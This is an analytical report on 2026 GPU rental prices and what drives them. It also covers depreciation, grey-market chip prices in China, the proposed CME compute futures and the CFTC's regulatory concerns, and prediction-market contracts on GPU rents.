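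Rents for the newest chips fell in November. SemiAnalysis recorded a 10 percent monthly drop in contract prices for the B300 and GB300, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. SpaceX, which now rents out xAI's chips, cut its rates for smaller Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 to $10–$12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

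Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that prices were falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and for work that doesn't need a fast network, while large, well-connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk is a seller in this market, and one of SpaceX's offers seems inconsistent with his claim. Sen reports that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5, when Ornn's transaction price was $6.53. A bulk discount or the later delivery date could explain some of that gap.

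### Testing the explanations

Rents rose while the supply of chips was growing quickly. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that the installed stock grew by about 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026 if chips take one quarter to start operating, or by a third if they take two. Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose by 36 percent between December and March, and hardly any chips were free. The quarter therefore resembles the bottom row of the invented example, in which supply grows but demand grows faster. These growth estimates don't subtract chips that owners retired, but retirements would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

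Much of the new demand probably came from serving models to users. SemiAnalysis points to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about three months, and to software agents that call a model many times to finish one job. In China, a leading AI app made free users who reached their limit wait a week, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*. Such rationing is good evidence of demand because it appears even when the service is free. Token counts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, also rose sharply from the spring, but this rise came too late to explain February's contract prices, and a16z cautions that OpenRouter gives only a partial view.

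Tunguz links jumps in the B200's price to new model releases, writing that every major release since September 2025 "preceded or coincided with" one. This is a loose test, because laboratories release models so often that almost any jump will fall near a release. A better test would compare price changes in the weeks after releases with those in all other weeks.

Memory shortages affected rents by limiting the supply of new servers. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned purchases. That kept chips off the market, but nobody has published how many. The timing also limits the effect, because a server ordered in January would not have been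 earning rent by February.

Higher memory prices don't directly raise the rent on existing chips, because their owners have already paid for the chips. The summer of 2026 provides a rough check of this. Tunguz reports a 20 percent rise in the price of HBM3e, a type of high-bandwidth memory, while B200 spot rents stayed flat.

Late deliveries can push customers from one chip generation to another. In March, providers were quoting dates in June or July for new Blackwell clusters, and Silicon Data had described waits of several months for the B200 as early as December. The gap between Ornn's B200 and H200 prices widened from $0.28 in early March to $1.80 in April, even though the H200 price also rose by about 55 percent. Blackwell was therefore especially scarce that spring, but either late deliveries or new models that need its larger memory could explain this.

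The figures to October fit the memory explanation better. The H200 and H100 belong to the same generation, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the standard H100 has 80. If customers had been renting whatever they could get in place of Blackwell, the two rents should have risen by similar amounts. The H200's rent rose more than four times as much as the H100's, which suggests that customers were paying for the extra memory, as they would to serve large models. This conclusion is tentative because Ornn does not disclose its trade counts.

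November's fall in prices has a clearer cause. The US government announced restrictions on data centres abroad that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The Business Times reported that Asian operators who had counted on Chinese tenants then began offering their capacity to US customers. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, called the result a temporary influx of supply. That is accurate for the US market, but worldwide the number of chips was unchanged and demand fell because a group of buyers had left. Jain also said that B300 prices had begun to fall in October, before the announcement, so the restrictions probably do not explain the whole fall.

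### What rising rents on old chips imply for depreciation

Depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over the years its owner expects to use it. If a chip cost $30,000, for example, the yearly charge would be $5,000 over six years or $10,000 over three. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation by overestimating how long chips last. Others in the dispute consider a life of about three years correct, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026).

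Rental prices in 2026 support longer estimates of a chip's useful life. An H100 rented out all year earns about $20,600 at $2.35 an hour and $14,900 at $1.70, a difference of more than one year's depreciation on the six-year schedule. Running costs are low by comparison. With its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws 1.5 to 1.9 kilowatts, so electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs less than 20 cents an hour. Owners therefore have reason to keep old chips running even at much lower rents, at least until they need the power connection for newer chips.

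The a16z analysis compares chip rents with a straight line that falls to zero over six years, and finds every chip's rent between 9 and 143 percent above it. Those figures don't fit a line that starts at January's price, because the H200's rent had risen by 160 percent since then and should have been more than 160 percent above a falling line. Either the line starts at a different point or the figures come from different dates. Old chips clearly kept their rental value better than a six-year straight-line decline would imply, but how much better is uncertain.

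Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a reason why the demand might last. It estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can do a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Companies that run such models themselves can rent older chips to do it. Ornn's lowest cost figures assume that the rented chips are always busy.

One year of high rents is weak evidence about what a chip will earn in 2029. Rental indices also leave out chips that have failed. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a study of the Titan supercomputer, whose GPUs ran for about 2.8 years on average before failing. That figure may not apply to an H100, because Titan started up in 2012 and replacement chips fitted in 2017 lasted considerably longer. But owners who lose even a tenth of their chips each year need to write them off faster than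 rents alone would suggest.

Resale prices are another reason for caution. Barkr, which publishes a resale price index, describes these prices as steadier than rents and has seen no sign that they follow rents with a delay. If second-hand buyers expected high rents to last, they would presumably bid more for the chips. Many owners also cannot collect the higher rents yet, because customers who signed in earlier years keep their old price until their contracts end.

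### Bandi's estimate and other academic work

*(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, a July 2026 paper by the economist Federico Bandi, treats the price of compute as information about the whole AI economy. Bandi argues that on the supply side the price reflects the cost of building and running data centres, which depends on the cost of chips and energy. On the demand side it reflects the value of training and inference, and ultimately how widely people adopt AI. The CFTC quotes this argument in its request for comment. The argument is a good reason to follow the price, but the identification problem remains, because the price combines the effects of supply and demand in a single number.

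Bandi cites a well-known model of electricity forward prices by Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon. Electricity is an apt comparison because unused GPU-hours, like unused electricity, cannot be stored for a later shortage, so a small mismatch between supply and demand can move the price a lot.

Bandi estimates that the compute installed in the last quarter of 2025 implies a gross service flow of about $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4 to 4.0 percent of US GDP. The gross service flow is the value of using the chips for a year, including use by their owners, before deducting depreciation and other costs. Economists value owner-occupied housing in a similar way, by estimating the rent the owners would otherwise pay.

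If the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted all ran all year, they would supply about 175 billion GPU-hours. Dividing Bandi's range by that number gives $2.45 to $7.42 per GPU-hour, close to the H100 prices in the guide to Silicon Data's index, which are $2.60 at neoclouds and $7.40 at hyperscalers. Bandi may have used different inputs, but uncertainty about which price to apply would produce a range about this wide.

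Bandi's upper figure looks too high as a measure of what the market would pay. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the revenue of the largest public clouds at about $350 billion, or about 65 percent of the public cloud market. That implies roughly $540 billion for the whole market, less than half of Bandi's upper figure. Internal use by Google, Meta and others accounts for part of the difference, since it produces no cloud revenue. Hyperscalers' list prices also overstate the value of the whole stock, because large customers pay less and the price would fall if owners tried to rent out every chip at once.

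Other academic work mostly uses prices as an input. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates training costs from cloud prices, by default those for three-year commitments. A few custom quotes requested for the study showed that actual prices could be substantially below the published ones. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) simulates token prices with an assumed volatility of 40 percent a year. *Pricing Portfolios of Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models the risk that several compute suppliers default together. None of these studies measures how much less compute customers rent when the price rises by, say, 10 percent. Without that figure, nobody can say how much of the 2026 price increase came from supply problems.

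### Prices of restricted chips in China

US rules bar Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China. Prices there could indicate how well the rules work, because smuggled chips should cost more when fewer get through. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) cites figures from several news organisations for the price of a server with eight B300s: about 4 million yuan in late 2025, 7 million in April 2026, over 8 million in June and around 22 million, or $3 million, by early December. US listings for similar servers ranged from $770,000 to $1.2 million.

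The price in China therefore rose more than fivefold in about a year, while Liquid Compute's B300 rent outside China rose by 58 percent. Worldwide demand cannot account for most of that difference, so most of it must have a cause specific to China. One possible cause is stricter enforcement. Another is that Chinese companies that used to rent B300s abroad lost that option in November and had to look for chips at home. This would raise the price even if smugglers brought in as many servers as before.

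Rents for older restricted chips show no such premium. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) lists an H100 server at 87,000 yuan a month with a one-year minimum. That is roughly $2.06 per GPU-hour at the exchange rate implied by the B300 figures, less than the $2.35 that SemiAnalysis reported for one-year contracts in March. The same bulletin lists H200s on a five-year contract at about $3.13, well below SpaceX's $5. This may be because China has a large stock of these chips from earlier years. An analyst would conclude that the export rules had little effect from H100 rents alone, but a large effect from B300 servers alone.

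The Chinese data is also poor. The December server price comes from three resellers, who benefit if buyers believe that chips are scarce. In October, Shanghai Metals Market found asking prices of 14.1 million to 18 million yuan for high-end servers but noted that no transaction had confirmed them. Some of the hardware on offer may not be available. Shanghai Metals Market's *Indices trade flat across the board* reports an offer of 256 H200 servers and warns of delivery problems with such machines in the region. A large Chinese cloud company now demands customs declarations and proof of ownership from anyone who leases it servers, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts*.

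Above all, the number of servers sold is unknown. A price of 22 million yuan is consistent with sales of a few dozen smuggled servers a month or several thousand, and the success of the export rules depends on how many are sold.

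## Compute futures and the search for a reliable settlement price

Rental indices show what chips cost to rent today. A futures market would add public prices for renting them in later months. A futures contract is a standard agreement, traded on an exchange, whose payout depends on a price at a later date. CME Group has the most prominent US plan for compute futures, but the plan needs a rental index that regulators and traders can trust.

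### The contracts CME plans

In August 2026 CME Group announced futures contracts for the H100 and the B200. Each contract would represent a month's rent for one chip, and its final value would depend on Silicon Data's index of hourly rents for that chip. At $2.60 per GPU-hour and 730 hours a month, one H100 contract would represent $1,898 of rent.

The contract would be settled in cash. When it ends, the losing side would pay the winning side the difference between the agreed price and the index, and no chips would change hands. The CFTC expects most compute derivatives to start this way because delivering computing capacity through an exchange would be difficult.

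According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), the contracts would trade on CME's electronic platform, and traders could also submit deals for clearing. In clearing, a central company stands between buyer and seller and guarantees payment to both. It collects losses every day, so anyone using the contracts as insurance needs cash on hand to cover them.

### A hedge for 1,000 chips

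Suppose a company expects to rent 1,000 H100s next June and worries that rents will rise. It buys 1,000 June contracts at $2.60, covering 730,000 GPU-hours. This example uses invented prices and assumes that the contract settles at the average index value for June.

If the index and the company's own rent both rise to $3.20, the company pays $438,000 more rent than it would have at $2.60. Its futures gain 1,000 × 730 × $0.60, which is also $438,000. If both prices fall to $2.20, the company loses $292,000 on the futures and saves the same amount in rent, so the net cost of renting the chips is $1,898,000 in both cases.

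The two amounts cancel only if the company's own price matches the index:

net cost per GPU-hour = futures price at purchase + (company's own price − index at settlement)

The part in brackets is the basis, the difference between the price this company pays and the index price. The basis is 40 cents in the last two rows of the table.

| Index in June | Company's own price | Rent | Futures gain or loss | Net cost |
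|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.20 | $3.20 | $2,336,000 | +$438,000 | $1,898,000 |
| $2.20 | $2.20 | $1,606,000 | −$292,000 | $1,898,000 |
| $3.20 | $3.60 | $2,628,000 | +$438,000 | $2,190,000 |
| $2.20 | $2.60 | $1,898,000 | −$292,000 | $2,190,000 |

In the last row, the company pays exactly the rent it expected and still loses $292,000, so it would have done better without the hedge.

This risk would be substantial for many buyers. CME Group's contracts would follow on-demand rents, while AI laboratories mostly rent on negotiated contracts, whose prices can move differently. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the 65-cent rise in the SemiAnalysis one-year price would have added $474,500 to a month's rent for 1,000 chips. A buyer who had hedged with futures that followed the SemiAnalysis composite, which fell by 4 cents, would have lost another $29,200. Silicon Data's index would probably have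 provided a better hedge, since neoclouds' on-demand prices were also rising in early 2026.

The company would also have to pay any losses on its futures daily. If the June futures price fell by 40 cents in January, it would owe $292,000 straight away, five months before it could benefit from cheaper rent. To protect the price of a one-year rental, it would need 12,000 contracts, 1,000 for each month, and the same fall across all of them would cost $3.5 million, which a start-up might not have in cash.

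Neoclouds have the opposite risk and would sell futures to protect their income. 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), a Chinese news report on the CME plan, adds that lenders could use futures to guard against a fall in the value of the GPUs that secure their loans. That hedge looks weaker because the contracts follow rents, and Barkr found that resale prices are steadier than rents.

### What a forward price reveals

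A forward curve is the set of prices agreed today for a series of later dates. It would be new public evidence about the AI industry, because each price reflects what traders with money at stake expect. Forward prices are not pure forecasts, however:

forward price = expected later price + risk premium

The premium is what one side pays the other to take on the risk, and it can be positive or negative. A June price of $2.60 could mean that traders expect $2.40 and worried buyers are paying 20 cents for protection, or that traders expect $2.80 and neoclouds are giving up 20 cents to secure their income. An analyst could estimate the premium by comparing years of forward prices with the rents that followed, but a new market doesn't have that data.

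In the electricity model that Bandi cites, prices occasionally spike, and buyers who fear a spike bid up the forward price. The premium is therefore higher when buyers expect strong or unpredictable demand, and the forward price can fall below the expected price when demand is low and steady. If compute behaves similarly, forward prices would overstate expected rents most when a shortage seems likely.

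Changes in the curve may be more useful than its level if the premium moves slowly. In November 2026, for example, a forward curve could have shown whether traders agreed with Liquid Compute's chief executive that the influx of supply from Asia was temporary. If they did, prices for the next few months would have fallen while prices for late 2027 barely moved.

An analyst can already get a crude forward price from rental contracts of different lengths. Suppose a three-month rental costs $2.80 per GPU-hour and a one-year rental costs $2.35. Ignoring interest, the implied price for the last nine months is (12 × $2.35 − 3 × $2.80) ÷ 9, or $2.20. Some of the drop from $2.80 is a discount for the longer commitment, so $2.20 is probably lower than the rental price that buyers and sellers expect for those months.

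A chip's age also affects its futures curve. Customers will generally pay less for an H100 in 2028 than in 2027, because faster chips will compete with it. A falling H100 curve is therefore weak evidence that compute will become plentiful, unless the B200 curve falls too.

### Why compute resembles electricity more than oil

For goods that traders can store, the forward price cannot rise far above today's price. If oil costs $70 a barrel, interest is 5 percent a year and storage costs 50 cents a barrel each month, then buying a barrel now and holding it for six months costs $74.75. If the six-month forward price were $80, a trader could do this and sell the oil forward for a guaranteed profit of $5.25 a barrel. Traders doing this would raise today's price and lower the forward price until the profit disappeared. The forward price can still fall far below today's price during a shortage, because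 oil that will only be available later cannot meet demand now.

Nobody can store GPU-hours, so the price for June delivery could be double or half today's without giving traders a risk-free profit. The CFTC points to electricity as a precedent for such markets, citing one of its earlier documents on why consumers must use power as it is produced.

An oil forward price partly reflects today's price plus the cost of storage. A forward price for compute delivered in June would give outsiders more information about June that isn't already in today's price.

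Compute differs from electricity in ways that should soften price spikes. A developer can postpone a training run until rents fall, although it cannot easily postpone answering its users. Someone who expects high rents can also buy chips and rent them out later, but this is a slow and risky substitute for storage because deliveries can take months and the buyer must eventually resell the chips.

### The CFTC's doubts

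The CFTC issued its request for comment on 19 August 2026, eight days after CME announced its launch date. The agency's preliminary view is that compute prices are set mainly in opaque deals between two parties, which leaves little current or historical data for an index. It also doubts that compute is yet fungible, meaning that one unit can replace another, because prices vary so much with provider, region and contract terms.

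The CFTC is also worried about liquidity and concentration. In a liquid market, traders can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much. In its request, the CFTC warns that dominant companies may have enough pricing power to manipulate prices or favour some customers. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, but the indices behind CME's contracts exclude them.

These concerns affect whether CME can list its contracts, because a US legal rule called Core Principle 3 allows an exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. For cash settlement, CFTC guidance calls for a price that is reliable, commercially acceptable, public and timely, and for an underlying market that is liquid and hard to manipulate. The CFTC asks whether any compute price series meets this standard. None clearly does, based on the evidence publishers have released.

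Another question in the request is whether the CFTC should allow a contract to settle on data that the agency cannot observe or verify. The choice is hard because an index of posted prices is easier to verify than one of private contracts but represents less of the market.

Futures could also change the index used to settle them. Without futures, a company that posts a misleading price mostly hurts its own sales. The CFTC asks whether cloud companies would publish different prices, restructure private deals or move capacity between customers once futures payouts depended on the index.

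The CFTC's leadership openly supports the new market. Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, as saying that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended improving the financial market for compute, to give start-ups and academics access to large amounts of it. GARP (2026) reports that the heads of CME and ICE sit on the CFTC's new Innovation Advisory Committee. It is therefore hard to dismiss the doubts in the CFTC's request for comment as hostility to the market.

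### How a seller could profit from moving an index

An invented example shows why a thin index is dangerous. A neocloud rents out 500 H100s on demand at a posted price of $2.60 and has many more on fixed-price contracts. Its quotes make up 25 percent of an index, the most that the CF Benchmarks draft allows one provider. The neocloud sells 20,000 futures contracts at the index price of $2.60, then cuts its posted price to $2.20 for the month in which they settle.

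If no other provider reacts, the index falls by a quarter of 40 cents, to $2.50:

gain on futures = 20,000 × 730 × $0.10 = $1,460,000

lost rent = 500 × 730 × $0.40 = $146,000

The neocloud makes ten times what it gives up. Its other chips earn the same as before because their rents are fixed. If competitors match the cut, the index falls further and the neocloud earns more on its futures. The trade also looks like ordinary hedging, since neoclouds have a good reason to sell futures.

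The size of the price cut doesn't affect whether the scheme is profitable. The neocloud profits whenever

number of contracts × its weight in the index > number of chips it rents out at the lower price

Here the left side is 5,000 and the right side is 500. If a broader index gave the neocloud a weight of 2 percent, the left side would be 400 and the neocloud would lose money. If the contract instead settled on one day's index value, the neocloud would need to cut its price only for that day, so its lost rent would drop to $4,800 while its gain stayed the same.

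An index of completed trades might not prevent this, because customers would actually rent chips at $2.20 and those trades would enter the index. The CFTC also asks about providers that direct capacity towards or away from a venue whose trades count towards the index, or that refuse to trade while the publisher is collecting prices. A provider could use these methods to push the index up as well as down.

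The example leaves out some obstacles. The neocloud needs buyers for 20,000 contracts, which represent about $38 million of rent, and a new market may not have enough. Manipulation is also illegal, but proving it could be hard because a cloud company can give ordinary commercial reasons for almost any price cut.

### Safeguards

Limits on how many contracts one trader can hold address the problem directly. In the example, a limit of 2,000 contracts would reduce the neocloud's gain to $146,000, equal to the rent it loses. Exchanges usually set such limits partly by estimating how much of the commodity sellers could deliver. The CFTC has to ask how anyone would make that estimate for compute, since nobody publishes the number of chips available to rent.

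Index publishers can make settlement prices more reliable by averaging prices over a longer period, capping each provider's weight and requiring a minimum number of trades. If a publisher sets the minimum too high, it may often have no valid price on the settlement date. If it then repeats an old value, as the CF Benchmarks draft allows, traders would take losses based on an outdated price.

The oil industry faced a similar problem because much of its trade is private and specialist publishers estimate the market price. In 2012 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published principles for these publishers, which are known as price reporting agencies. Under the principles, an agency should publish its method and briefly explain each price, including the number and volume of trades behind it and any use of judgement. It should generally give completed trades priority over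 bids and offers. It should also consult users before changing its method, control conflicts of interest, keep records for at least five years and hire an outside auditor.

These rules would improve the compute indices considerably, but they would do less about the neocloud in the example, because it gives the publisher no false information. It rents out real chips at the price it posts. To catch this behaviour, an exchange needs to see both the neocloud's futures position and its activity in the rental market.

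Core Principle 4 already requires US exchanges to detect and prevent manipulation. The CFTC asks whether exchanges should also have information-sharing agreements with every rental venue and cloud company whose prices enter the index. Such agreements would be the most useful of these safeguards for posted-price indices, but cloud companies might refuse to sign them. If only companies that agreed could contribute prices, the index could draw on fewer prices.

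### Arguments over the listing

The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by 29 October 2026, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). One came from the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group that shares its name with a crypto trading platform. *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the group's argument that futures would reduce risk for data centre operators and their lenders, who lose money when rents fall, and for AI developers and companies that serve models, whose costs increase when token prices rise. The group wants the CFTC to permit several competing indices, provided that each meets reliability standards, and it supports limits on positions and borrowing.

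The group also wants perpetual futures, which never expire. Buyers and sellers make regular funding payments to each other that keep the contract's price near the index. A company with a continuing need for chips would not have to replace expiring contracts every month, but the funding payments would make its costs less predictable. Perpetual futures would also add less to public knowledge than dated futures, because they have a single price that stays close to today's rent rather than separate prices for June, July and August.

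Don Wilson, the head of the trading firm DRW, said in CME Group's May announcement that the lack of a way to hedge had held back spending on data centres. Lenders would plausibly charge less if borrowers could lock in their income. But companies planned record spending in 2026 without futures, and long take-or-pay contracts already protect many lenders. DRW also backs Silicon Data and would benefit if the futures market succeeded.

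The case against early approval is that a futures price can look more reliable than the data used to settle it. If the index is based on few trades, hedgers pay for protection that may fail, and outsiders see a precise forward curve that partly reflects noise or manipulation. Supporters can reply that futures would attract more traders and encourage sellers to report their deals, which would improve the index. Both arguments are reasonable, and together they support a cautious start with low position limits and published trade counts. Such a market could show within a year or so whether the underlying data was improving.

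CME says the CFTC has treated it unfairly. CME's chairman, Terry Duffy, questioned the CFTC's long review when the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). Duffy has a commercial interest in complaining about a competitor, but he has a point about the index, because a prediction-market contract that pays $1 if the H100 rental price is above $2.60 also depends on a rental price. If the index were at $2.59, pushing it up two cents would turn that contract from worthless into a full payout, so a fixed payment doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the index.

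The legal route may explain part of the difference in treatment. An exchange can ask the CFTC to approve a new contract, or it can certify that the contract follows the rules, which doesn't require the CFTC's approval. CME's long wait suggests that it asked for approval.

### What was trading in December 2026

CME planned to open trading in compute futures on 5 October. Campbell reported in The Information in September that approval would not come in time (*Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). According to 金融界, the CFTC had told CME on 21 September that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and that it would extend its review by 45 days, to 9 November. Carmen Li of Silicon Data called the extra scrutiny normal for a new type of derivative.

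In late October, Duffy was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). The outcome of the review is unconfirmed, so the contracts are best treated as planned until CME or the CFTC confirms a start date.

ICE plans rival futures on Ornn's indices. *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) lists Architect as another competitor and notes that CME, ICE and Architect use different benchmarks. The choice of benchmark could matter a great deal to a hedger. On 1,000 chips, futures bought at the level of Ornn's H100 index before its jump in May 2026 would have gained about $850,000 if they settled at the peak, but about $580,000 if they settled after the fall.

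On 3 December 2026, Compute Desk (2026) announced that futures contracts for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 were open for trading in Europe, on a venue that the Cypriot financial regulator supervises. They settle in cash, in dollars, and only professional members of the venue can trade them. The index publisher says it uses verified private deals for large amounts of reserved capacity. If so, these futures should suit a company with negotiated contracts better than CME's on-demand indices would, but outsiders will find the prices harder to check. The announcement gives no trading volumes, and the daily price of a contract that hardly anyone trades may be no more than one dealer's quote.

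## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

In November 2026, Newcomer reported that CME Group and ICE still had no approval for their compute futures. By then, traders had been betting on GPU rents for months in prediction markets, where people trade contracts on whether stated events will happen. The contract prices give outsiders a free forecast of GPU rents, but traders have bet very little money on these contracts.

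### From one contract to a distribution

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) describes a contract on whether Nvidia's H200 would rent for more than $5 an hour on average in August 2026. On 6 August it cost 30 cents on Kalshi, a US prediction market. A buyer therefore risked 30 cents to win 70, which is a good bet only if the chance is above 30 percent, while selling is a good bet only if the chance is lower. The price should therefore settle near traders' combined estimate of the chance, apart from fees, interest and any premium that hedgers pay.

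One contract covers only one price level. When an exchange lists several levels for the same chip and date, an analyst can work out the chance of each range between them:

chance of a range = chance of exceeding its lower end − chance of exceeding its upper end

Suppose that traders see a 95 percent chance that a GPU-hour will cost more than $2.00, a 70 percent chance for $2.50, 30 percent for $3.00 and 5 percent for $3.50. To get an average price from these invented figures, an analyst has to assume an average price within each range. The table uses the midpoint of each range between $2.00 and $3.50, and assumes that prices below $2.00 average $1.75 and prices above $3.50 average $3.75.

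| Price range | Chance | Assumed average price | Chance × price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2.00 | 5% | $1.75 | $0.0875 |
| $2.00 to $2.50 | 25% | $2.25 | $0.5625 |
| $2.50 to $3.00 | 40% | $2.75 | $1.1000 |
| $3.00 to $3.50 | 25% | $3.25 | $0.8125 |
| Above $3.50 | 5% | $3.75 | $0.1875 |
| Total | 100% | | $2.75 |

The implied mean is $2.75, but it depends on the assumptions. If a severe shortage would send the price to $6.00, using that figure for the top range raises the mean to $2.86. Prices could also bunch near one end of each of the three middle ranges, which could move the mean by up to 22.5 cents in either direction. Contracts at more closely spaced price levels would reduce this second error.

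Unlike a single futures price, the event contracts in the example also show how uncertain traders are. They give a 10 percent chance of a price below $2.00 or above $3.50, which would matter to a lender deciding how much to lend against a neocloud's income.

The calculation needs recent trades at every level. If the $3.00 contract last traded at 30 cents this morning and the $3.50 contract last traded at 35 cents a week ago, the chance of a price between them comes out at minus 5 percent. In *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, an analysis for the data company Dune, Armani (2026) therefore uses only levels that traded and leaves out weeks when the contracts give no usable reading.

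### The GPU contracts

By late July 2026, Kalshi had contracts on five Nvidia chips and its main rival, Polymarket, had contracts on three. Both platforms settle them on Ornn's rental price index, according to *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices*, a report from the data company Allium (Denk and Shehdula, 2026). Polymarket may have exceptions, because Carmen Li of Silicon Data told Semafor that the platform's users already settled some bets on her company's prices.

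The contracts differ in what they measure. Kalshi offers weekly and monthly contracts, and its August contract on the H200 used the month's average price. Polymarket offers ranges for the year-end price. Breen reports in *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards* that Polymarket's US exchange, Polymarket US, certified a contract that pays if Ornn's index for the H100 SXM is at least $2.50 on 15 March 2027. The same filing allows similar contracts on the H200, A100, B200 and RTX 5090, and on the price of AI tokens. A one-day spike could decide the March contract but would barely move a monthly average, so the two kinds of contract can give different probabilities for the same price level.

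In July 2026, Kalshi began publishing forward curves for the B200, H200 and A100 GPUs. The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power* explains that an algorithm joins the weekly and monthly contracts, which extend up to a year ahead, into a single curve. *Kalshi Extends Its Exchange Model to GPU Pricing* (Chepkova, 2026) describes the curve as a reference price for private deals; companies that want protection against price changes must trade the underlying contracts, because nobody can trade the curve itself.

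In its announcement, Kalshi says its compute forward curves have the accuracy of a crowd (Markets Media, *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves*, 2026). That depends on how many people trade the contracts for distant months, which Kalshi did not disclose. The curves also contain no evidence beyond those contracts, so they can't be used to check them.

*Trump administration orders Kalshi to scrap AI price tracker* (Albergotti and Hoffman, 2026) reported on 15 September that the administration had acted over national security concerns. The term "AI price tracker" best fits Kalshi's forward curves. It is uncertain whether the order also affected the contracts, so anyone using Kalshi's GPU prices from after that date should first confirm that the relevant market stayed open.

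### How much money is behind the prices

Allium counted $4.4 million of notional volume in Kalshi's GPU markets through 27 July 2026, compared with $285,000 on Polymarket. Notional volume usually counts each contract at its full $1 payout, so buying a contract for 30 cents adds $1 to the total.

Polymarket's total may depend heavily on one deal. In June, Polymarket (2026) announced a "six-figure" trade on H100 rental prices between FalconX, a crypto broker, and AneraLabs, a company that builds markets in AI capacity. If Allium's count includes this deal, the deal made up at least 35 percent of Polymarket's total by late July.

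Traders held about 517,000 open contracts on Kalshi in July, according to Allium's figures in Roberts's article. Each contract pays at most $1, so the total payout across all five chips and every date could be at most $517,000. The invented company in the previous section needed $438,000 from its futures to cover a 60-cent rise in one month's rent on 1,000 H100s, so a single mid-sized customer could have needed most of that payout.

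Later figures are also small. Benzinga's *Kalshi's Nvidia Compute Markets Hit $4.4M* (2026), citing a count by Bloomberg Opinion, reported in late August that Kalshi's most popular GPU market for that month had drawn just over $100,000. Kalshi's markets on memory chip prices, which opened on 1 August, had drawn $13,000 by the time of Armani's analysis.

Kalshi as a whole grew sharply during the autumn, but mostly in sport. UA.News' *Институциональный объем торгов Kalshi вырос на 4 124%*, relaying a Fortune report, puts institutional trading at $26.3 billion in October, up from $623 million in April. In the 30 days to 20 November, sports contracts and combination bets made up about 85 percent of Kalshi's total volume, and finance and economics together less than 1 percent.

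Large companies have reasons to avoid Kalshi. Its traders must deposit their entire possible loss in advance, whereas futures traders deposit only part of it. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, told Roberts that Kalshi lacks the infrastructure and capital to transfer large compute risks safely, and he expects established exchanges and banks to do most of this business. Kalshi's head of research, Nicole Kagan, replied that the company is not trying to serve the whole market and that its advantage is the data it gets from opening new markets quickly.

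### Forecasts and outcomes

In Armani's reading, the rent implied by Kalshi's H100 contracts rose from about $1.70 in March 2026 to about $2.75 in mid-August. The implied rents for the B200 and H200 rose by nearly 80 percent. These movements agree with the rental indices, but traders can see the Ornn index while they trade, so the agreement is weak evidence that the contracts add any information about future rents beyond the current index.

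Allium tested the forecasts from six completed weekly markets on the B200's price. Two days before settlement, the median forecast was about 10 percent away from the final price but within 2.2 percent of the price at the time. Predicting no change would have been about as accurate. Benzinga, which has a data agreement with Kalshi, reports the result fairly and cautions that six markets are too few to support a conclusion.

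A forecast can reasonably stay close to the current price, because today's price is the best forecast available when price changes are unpredictable. But a forecast that nearly copies the Ornn index adds almost nothing for an outsider who can already read it.

Longer forecasts are a better test. On 17 August, Ornn's index was $6.17 for the B200 and $4.99 for the H200. Polymarket traders gave the B200 a 65 percent chance of finishing 2026 below $6.00 and the H200 a 60 percent chance of finishing below $5.00. According to Roberts, Kalshi's forward curves also suggested fairly constant costs.

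The H200 forecast had gone badly by the time SpaceX was offering its own H200s for early 2027. Ornn's price was then $6.53, 31 percent higher than in August, and would have to fall 23 percent before the end of December for most Polymarket traders to be right. Their odds could still have been right, because an outcome with a 40 percent chance should happen fairly often.

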